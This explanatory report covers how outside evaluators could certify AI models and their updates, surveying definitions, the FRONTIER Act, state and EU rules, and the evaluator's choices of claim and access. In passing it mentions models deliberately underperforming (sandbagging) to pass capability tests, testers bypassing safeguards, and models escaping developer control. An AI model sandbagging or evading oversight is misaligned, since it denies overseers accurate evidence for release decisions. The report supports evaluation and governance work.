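# Certifying AI models and their updates by outside safety evaluators

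## What it means to certify an AI model

A certificate is a dated statement by an independent body that a named thing meets a named standard under stated conditions. Most people know certificates from electrical goods. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), 22 billion products a year carry the safety mark of UL, an American testing organisation. Certifying an AI model, the software behind a chatbot or a coding agent, would be similar. An outside evaluator, meaning a person or organisation other than the developer, would examine the model and state that it is safe enough to release or to keep in use.

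Almost nobody certifies AI models yet. Outside evaluators do test them, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged in late September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But testing a model is very different from certifying it, and public discussion tends to confuse the two.

### Evaluating, auditing, certifying, accrediting

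The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification of AI by outsiders. Product regulators use stricter terms from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain these terms in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

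Evaluating a model means measuring something about it. An evaluator might give it a few hundred hacking problems and count how many it solves, or build a scenario in which lying would help it finish a task and record how often it lies. Product regulators would call this testing, by which they mean that a laboratory reports its results without stating whether the product passes. Someone else may use the report to make a decision, but a score of 40% on a hacking test is neither a pass nor a fail until someone has set a threshold.

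Auditing a company means examining how it behaves as well as what it has built. ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering records and other facts and judging objectively how far they meet set requirements. An auditor of an AI developer might check whether the safety team finished its tests before the launch, or whether executives followed the company's own rule about when to hold a model back. The term is used more loosely in AI. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" to cover tests of models as well as checks on the company's claims and practices, if the auditor has deep access to non-public information. ("Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.) They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, although they counted one review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, among the first examples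 at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In that review, METR examined a report on sabotage risk written by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

Certifying a model adds a decision about whether it meets specific requirements. ISO, the international standards organisation, describes certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets such requirements. If the manufacturer gives the assurance about its own product, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. According to Carnahan and Phelps, declarations generally suit cases where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. AI developers usually release a new model with a "system card", a report on its abilities and risks. A system card is closest to a supplier's declaration, but only loosely, because there is seldom an outside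 standard for the developer to declare conformity with.

In accreditation, a separate body checks whether an organisation is fit to issue certificates. The definition that Carnahan and Phelps quoted in 2018 mentioned only competence. The 2020 wording in ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* adds impartiality and consistent operation, which both matter in AI because evaluators depend on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues called for an accreditation programme for AI auditors in January 2026. Californian law and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, instead use the term "independent verification organisation" for an evaluator that government designates or licenses.

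None of the four guarantees the others. A skilled tester may have no accreditation, and an accredited body can certify a product against a weak standard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard meant to ensure electrical safety is inadequate if it covers the cord but ignores the heating element. Likewise, a certificate that a model refuses to help with biological weapons would give a business no reason to trust the model with company files.

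### How cars get their approval

Car regulators combine these pieces in a system called type approval. The manufacturer submits documents that specify a design, a "technical service" tests a sample rather than every car, and an approval authority issues the certificate. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency does both the testing and the approving. According to its *Type Approval for Automotive Systems and Components*, it records the product's specification, approves only that specification, and treats it as frozen. Before any approval, the manufacturer must also show that cars coming off the line will keep matching the sample, a requirement that the agency's *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* calls "conformity of production". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), authorities also assess, designate and monitor the technical services, which is the counterpart to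 accreditation.

Manufacturers can change an approved car, but they have to tell the authority. For a minor change, the Vehicle Certification Agency may review only documents. If the change affects information on the certificate, the agency issues an extension to it. The European Union regulation also requires an extension when the authority needs further inspections or tests to verify that the car still complies.

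Software made this harder, because a manufacturer can now alter a car after selling it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), therefore requires approval of the manufacturer's update process as well as the car. The manufacturer obtains a time-limited certificate for its system of managing updates. For each update, it must then consider which approved systems the new software may affect and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes this approach as audit-based, with interviews and a review of the management system, and very different from conventional regulation.

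Certifying an AI model is only partly like certifying a car. AI is easier in one respect, since copies of a model are exact and evaluators don't have to check each one for manufacturing defects. But a braking test has an agreed procedure and pass mark, and a car that stops on the test track will very probably stop on the road. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that evaluation results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Car testers also save effort by agreeing with the manufacturer on the worst case in a product range and testing only that one. AI evaluators have no equally dependable way to pick the most dangerous of a hundred variants of a model before testing them.

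### How developers and others make and change a model

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how a computer turns an input into an output. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions slightly. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Pre-training gives the model most of its general knowledge, including some that a malicious user might want. The resulting model can continue a text fluently, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones.

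Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, on judgements about which of two answers is better, and on tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that has to pass tests. Most trained refusals and much of the model's skill at long tasks come from this stage. Because post-training costs far less than starting again, a developer can repeat it after release and serve the new weights under the old product name.

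It is unclear when in this process a model counts as "new" and needs a certificate. Developers' staff may use a model well before the public can. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluator Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. Some evaluators want to test models during training for that reason.

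Customers also change models through fine-tuning, which means any further training of an existing model. A business might upload a few thousand examples of its own correspondence to a developer's service, which then trains a private variant that writes in the house style. Under the definition that Brundage and colleagues use, hosting such training does not by itself make a company a developer, so a certification scheme needs a rule for who is responsible for the variant.

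The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. People then fine-tune them, compress them to run on cheaper machines, merge them with other models, or train the refusals out. Some publish their modified versions, but the original developer has no list of the ones kept private and cannot recall them. Brundage and colleagues limited their auditing proposal to models whose weights stay with the company, and said only part of the proposal is relevant to open-weight models.

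Many other changes do not alter the weights. Users always interact with a system made up of the model and whatever surrounds it: standing instructions, tools, filters, memory and monitoring. The developer writes the instructions in ordinary language and can rewrite them in minutes. Tools let the model search the web, run programs or send email. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to attempt one once it has access to a command line. Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. Some products also send each question to one of several models, so a new routing rule can change which model replies without any visible change to the product.

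| Change | Who makes it | Do the weights change? | Would an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training of a new model | Developer | Yes, from scratch | Usually at release; earlier internal use tends to stay private |
| More post-training of a released model | Developer | Yes | Only if the developer announces it or changes the version name |
| Customer fine-tuning | Customer, through a hosted service | Yes, in a private variant | No; only the customer and the host know |
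| Derivative of an open-weight model | Anyone with the weights | Usually | Only if its maker publishes it |
| New instructions | Developer, or a business building on the model | No | Rarely |
| New tools or memory | Developer, business or user | No | Often, when they are advertised features; private set-ups stay hidden |
| New filters, monitoring or access limits | Developer or host | No | Rarely, except through a change in what the system refuses |

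A certificate therefore has to specify exactly what it covers. Suppose a model can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack, but a filter catches nearly all such requests. An evaluator could reasonably approve the system with the filter but not the model alone. If the developer later loosened the filter, the certificate would no longer describe the system in use, even if the model's weights hadn't changed. Nor would it cover a copy of the weights running elsewhere without the filter. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one component as if it were the whole. They extend the point to the company, since a model can do harm inside a developer that never releases it.

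Checking that a model is still the one that was certified is easy for some evaluators and close to impossible for others. Anyone who holds the weights can compute a digital fingerprint of the file, which will in practice change if even one number does. An evaluator who reaches the model only over the internet can send the same questions every week, but models answer with some randomness, so a different reply may not mean a different model. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only this second kind of access in December 2025. Assessments at the time were one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders the access needed to reassess them. They propose a "live" certificate that states its assumptions and expires or goes to review when a material change breaks them. That seems right in principle, but it depends on somebody noticing the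 change.

### The evaluators, and what they issue

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR he estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as mostly nonprofit. The best-known evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The nonprofit SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. The consulting firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which have tested models before release.

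Most of these organisations report findings and do not issue certificates. A typical finding, in an example that Brundage and colleagues wrote for a short engagement, is that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An evaluator who reports this has not declared that three weeks was enough or that the system is safe. Sometimes the public does not see the findings either. When AVERI, a nonprofit research institute, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, it gave the company a confidential report and no safety score was published, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

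This restraint looks justified for now, because there are few standards to certify against. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers that belong to the forum, says outsiders can confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. All three uses can help a company decide about a release, but none requires a public pass mark. The forum acknowledged that different assessors' results are hard to compare without technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities. Several evaluators have since adopted a standard called AEF-1, but as NPR describes it, the standard covers the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest, not whether a model passes or fails.

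An evaluator could certify something narrower today, such as that a developer followed its own published rules before a release. Such a certificate would be only as useful as the rules. Going further depends on three questions. The first is whether evaluators can certify updates as well as new models, when a finding may be out of date within weeks and outsiders can't see many of the changes. The second is how many evaluators the work would take. The third is how anyone can trust the evaluators' verdicts while the companies being assessed control the evaluators' access and sometimes their funding.

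## What laws and company pledges ask of outside evaluators

No American or European law in force in early December 2026 requires a developer to obtain a certificate for a general-purpose AI model before releasing it. Lawmakers have mostly chosen instead to have the developer publish a safety framework, a set of rules for measuring severe risks and deciding what to do about them. An outsider then checks whether the developer follows the framework, or whether the framework is adequate. The most detailed scheme of this kind is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed.

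### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers of developer

The bill covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

Any company that has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of deployment. The report must include the results of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of third-party involvement, which may be none.

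Larger companies have heavier duties, with size measured over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would not require evaluators to look at bad medical advice or a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

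Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outsider every year to audit whether they had followed it. The auditor needs no government licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. The developer must give the auditor timely access to records, staff and systems, but may require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the framework, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest among the people who did the work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

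A company with lax rules could pass such an audit, so the bill has a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks. A framework must also explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk of crossing its danger thresholds and to check that its safeguards work. That gives outsiders some role in testing models, but the bill doesn't specify when they test or how much time they get.

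### The IVO assesses the developer and does not approve each model

A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess the company continuously, covering its internal use of models as well as its public releases. It would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months.

Unlike the annual auditor, the IVO judges whether the company's framework is adequate as well as whether the company obeyed it. It assesses whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

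This looks very hard to apply. An organisation good at measuring whether a model can plan a cyberattack has no obvious expertise in forecasting the model's benefits, and an optimistic enough forecast could justify a lot of risk. Different IVOs might also apply different tests, since each licence applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would limit the differences by rejecting inadequate plans and setting minimum requirements for assessments.

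The IVO sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the developer's plan is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer files a response with the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

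The bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation of the risks it has detected. A senior IVO official certifies only that the report is accurate, that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts, and that the work complied with the regulations. Nobody approves a model at any stage, so a developer could release a new one the day after receiving a report without the IVO's permission.

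The drafting is not perfectly consistent on this. One clause refers to "models verified by the IVO", and another requires the Under Secretary to find that an applicant's plan will ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models it assesses. In practice, an IVO would have to test models or study other people's tests to judge the safeguards, but its finding would still be about how the developer handles risk.

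Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a release on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that concludes a model poses such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding.

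### What a modification would set off

The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing the weights and adding a new feature.

This definition has two problems. It is nearly circular, since a change is substantial if it calls for an assessment, and the term is meant to identify which changes call for one. It also concerns deployment, and a developer that retrains a model and serves the new weights under the old name, with the same features, has arguably not changed how the model is deployed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria, and much would depend on them. The developer makes the initial judgement, using a process it describes in its own framework.

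Suppose a very large developer receives a favourable IVO report and, three weeks later, lets an existing model operate users' computers. If the developer considers this a substantial change, it must publish a new transparency report by launch day, including the results of any risk assessment it has done under its framework. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment by an IVO, but the IVO has no automatic duty to test the new version.

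The IVO must send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days if it determines that its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid because of new information, emergent capabilities or material changes to the model. The same applies if the corrections it recommended would no longer be enough, or if something the developer told the government has become inaccurate. The developer then has seven days to reply to the IVO, which has another seven to give its opinion. The developer must file its response with the government within 21 days of receiving the report, so the filing can arrive four weeks after the IVO reached its conclusion. The updated model can stay in use throughout, unless the developer withdraws it or the Secretary issues an emergency order.

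The seven days start at the IVO's determination, not at the update, so the rule works only if the IVO learns of the change quickly. The bill entitles the IVO to information on request and refers to "ongoing monitoring", but it doesn't require anyone to tell the IVO about each update. The Under Secretary could perhaps add that requirement by regulation.

The rules for updates are far stricter under emergency orders. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order against a model also covers any version made by changing its weights, including by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The drafters evidently could have written a similar rule for favourable findings, but they left it to the IVO to monitor whether those findings still hold after an update.

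### Independence, immunity and capacity

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the developer chooses the auditor for its annual compliance audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

The rules for IVOs aim to be stricter, but most have not been written yet. The Under Secretary would have to issue regulations on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding and revenue, and each IVO's checks on its own staff and leaders. An applicant must demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence, and loses the licence if a material change compromises that independence. It is unclear how this requirement fits with developers retaining the IVOs, presumably for a fee. An IVO may subcontract specialised work, for example on biological weapons, but the subcontractor must meet the same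 conflict rules and the IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment.

IVOs would also get broad legal protection. If a catastrophic risk of an assessed model materialised, nobody could sue an IVO that held a licence at the time of the assessment, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Victims who lost only property would have no claim. The plaintiff would have to prove wilful misconduct, and that it caused the death or injury, by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that acted consistently with its obligations and the government's rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

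There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because a small nonprofit could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work if it faced that liability. But immunity this wide removes most of the pressure that lawsuits put on careless professionals. The main remaining pressure is the risk of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO good reason to report all the weaknesses it finds, and possibly some reason to overstate them.

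The drafters seem to have expected a shortage of evaluators. Very large developers get a year to retain an IVO, starting from the day the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are of the industry and what keeps others from entering the market.

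### Where the bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

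The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

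The new version would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that it would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

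Even if Congress acted quickly, IVO reports would not appear soon. If it enacted the July text on 1 July 2027 and the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the first licence would come at the end of 2027. Developers would then have until about the end of 2028 to retain an IVO.

### California regulates the evaluators

California has two laws on who may audit AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, but it does not require developers to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026.

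SB 813 was originally much closer to a certification law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an earlier version in which the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications and to withdraw certification from models that fell short. A developer sued over injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time. Legislators removed all of this. Under the final law, the state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measurements to use, and designation is voluntary.

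The legal reward for developers shrank too. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, a company's audit under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model, though the exact meaning of this is unclear. This gives developers a weaker reason to volunteer than the earlier presumption did. But a near-guarantee in court would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to them, so the change may have been for the better.

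AB 1405 binds auditors, who from 1 January 2029 must register with the agency before they offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of hacking ability that no state law requires seems to fall outside this definition.

The independence rules in AB 1405 are more concrete than those in the federal bill. Mondaq lists three:

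- An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign a person who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit, at the company under audit, in the previous 12 months.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations. The agency can remove a violator from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants in good standing count as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements, which may draw accounting firms into the field. IVOs must also report every year on their methods, governance and any funding that bears on their independence.

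On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought several deadlines forward. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, instead of the statute's deadline of 1 January 2028. The register of auditors is also due to open in 2027, but Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

The order also directed the agency to work with national experts and recommend further measures by 16 November 2026. The options included placing IVOs on site at frontier developers and having IVOs verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. They also included a government-verified "kill switch" and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. Compulsory verification would bring California close to the federal IVO assessment, but recommendations alone would not bind developers.

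### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, is the first state law to require audits of developers. These annual independent audits begin in 2028 and cover compliance with the law's safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. California's earlier law, SB 53, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Of the three states, only Illinois has set a date for regular outside checks.

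The European Union comes closer to requiring outside tests of the model itself. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider may do the testing itself, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model and may appoint independent experts to do so. These duties have applied to providers since 2 August 2025. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, and gives providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

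Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to running their own tests. They are excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception sensibly allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it also weakens the commitment as that shortage gets worse.

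The Code is also stricter about updates than the American laws. A signatory has to revise its report to the Commission's AI Office when a change materially undermines its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. More post-training or new tools can both have that effect. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before offering the changed model in the Union. For its most capable models it generally has to send an updated report at least every six months. But the signatory judges whether a change is large enough to matter, and the AI Office receives a report and does not issue a certificate. (A separate European rule covers how much fine-tuning turns another company into the provider of a new model.)

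Elsewhere, the AI Act provides for true certificates for some "high-risk" systems with specified uses, such as certain kinds of biometric identification. An accredited outside body may have to assess such a system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. However, most high-risk uses on the Act's list need only the provider's own assessment. This part of the Act does not cover general-purpose models as such. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed to delay it.

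### Pledges and government testing

In September 2026, six large developers also pledged to work with an outside evaluator, but a company can keep that pledge without giving the evaluator a say over a release.

Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the Illinois legislation and helped shape New York's, Broadband Breakfast reports. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers the subject, expects less industry resistance to a federal law on the same model because the companies have already influenced its terms. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. This agreement makes some auditing law more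 likely, but it is weaker evidence that the law would be demanding, since Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the state laws it would be modeled on.

Some members of Congress would rather have the government do the testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created only a voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would make government reviews mandatory. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

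Under their bill, the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency (NSA) would review covered models before release and again before a substantially modified version is deployed. It would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying. Of the American proposals described here, this comes closest to requiring approval of each model. But the developer may deploy anyway if the government misses its deadline, so a shortage of reviewers would lead to releases without a completed review.

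### No certificate for every update

| Instrument | Who is covered | What outsiders assess | How often | What an update sets off | Who may assess | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Large developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Yearly | No extra audit | Competent third party without a financial interest | Bill, not passed |
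| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Very large developers | Adequacy of framework, governance and risk mitigation | At least every six months | A supplemental report if the IVO finds its earlier conclusions invalid; an extra assessment if government orders one | Licensed IVO | Bill, not passed |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Risks of an AI system or model | No required audit | No required audit | Designated IVO | Law; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
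| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | No required audit | No required audit | Registered auditor | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Compliance with the law's safeguards | Yearly | Audits follow the calendar | Independent auditor | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The model | With the developer's risk assessment | A new risk assessment if the change undermines the old one | Qualified independent evaluator, if the developer can find one | Voluntary; in use |
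| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered models | The model | Before release | A new review if the modification is substantial | NSA | Bill, not passed |

None of these laws or pledges requires a certificate for every update. Those that address updates cover only changes above some threshold of importance, and except in the NSA bill, the developer or its chosen evaluator largely decides whether a change crosses that threshold.

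Some threshold is unavoidable, since a 30-day review of every rewritten instruction would be absurd. The more serious gap is that none of these laws or pledges clearly requires a developer to give its outside evaluator a complete list of updates, including those it considers minor. Without that list, the evaluator can't check whether the developer classified its updates correctly. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a very large developer could spend up to six months serving the public a retrained model that its IVO has never examined and still comply fully.

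## Assessing a new model, from scope to verdict

Before testing a new model, an outside evaluator has to decide what to certify. "Safe enough" is too vague to test, so the evaluator needs a narrower claim. That choice affects which access to ask for, which tests to run and how the finding could turn out to be wrong.

### Three claims an evaluator could certify

An evaluator could certify that the model lacks a dangerous capability. This is the most reassuring claim, because a model that can't carry out a serious cyberattack still can't if someone steals its weights, at least until someone trains it further. To support the claim, the evaluator sets a threshold, switches off the refusals and filters, and tries hard to get the model over the threshold without succeeding.

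A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability, for example, if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Evaluators can't test the first ability directly, since that would mean attacking power grids and hospitals, so they use stand-ins. They may then wrongly conclude that a model falls short of the threshold because the stand-in was poor, because they gave up too early, or because the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging).

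An evaluator could instead accept that the model is dangerous and certify that its safeguards hold, using evidence from skilled people attacking the finished product. This claim has to specify how skilled, patient and well informed the attacker is, because without those limits it would probably be false of every product on the market. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had examined. Even a carefully limited claim fails if real attackers are more inventive than the hired ones, or if the weights leak and someone runs the model without the filters.

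The third option is to certify that the developer followed its own safety framework. The evaluator reads dated test records and the minutes of the release decision, interviews staff, and repeats some of the company's tests. Ordinary auditors already know how to do much of this work. Of the three claims, only this one covers whether executives overruled the safety team. The claim can be wrong if the records are incomplete or staff mislead the evaluator. It can also be true of a dangerous model if the framework is weak.

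For any one kind of risk, a sensible scheme would probably require the framework claim plus one of the other two. A model needs a good filter against requests for help with a cyberattack only if it can provide that help. The strongest models are becoming capable of helping, at least with hacking, so their certificates would have to rely on safeguards, which are harder to vouch for.

### Weights, system or company

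A capability claim is mainly about the weights and the tools the model had during the test. A safeguards claim is about a system in a particular configuration, and a framework claim is about a company.

A correct finding about one object can mislead people about another, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They warn about riskier internal models and later changes to filters, and also that each component may pass alone while the assembled product fails. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm inside a program that chains many small steps. A company may also protect its public service well but neglect the servers that store the weights.

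They conclude that evaluators should assess the whole company. That makes sense for a yearly assessment of a large developer. For a certificate that has to be ready by launch day, a narrow object is more realistic, provided the evaluator identifies it exactly by the fingerprint of the weights, the version of each filter and of the standing instructions, the tools available, and the type of account.

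An evaluator who tests a model before release can still influence the release decision, but the developer may not have finished the version being tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), and OpenAI launched the model later that month. Certifying the launched model would have required someone to confirm that nothing relevant had changed since the test.

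### Agreeing access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as its scores for each possible next word fragment. White-box access covers the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents.

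Black-box access can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, if the developer removes the safeguards first. It provides much weaker evidence that a capability is absent. To check for absence, an evaluator would want to train the model a little on the dangerous task, to see whether the ability appears, and to examine its internals for signs of sandbagging. To assess safeguards, the evaluator needs the product exactly as customers get it and a way to switch off one layer of safeguards at a time. Otherwise a strong filter can hide that the model behind it refuses almost nothing. A framework assessment depends much more on documents and interviews than on the model.

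Developers have real reasons to be careful. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, list seven security risks of letting outsiders in:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypass of its safety measures
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

They argue that developers currently restrict access out of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

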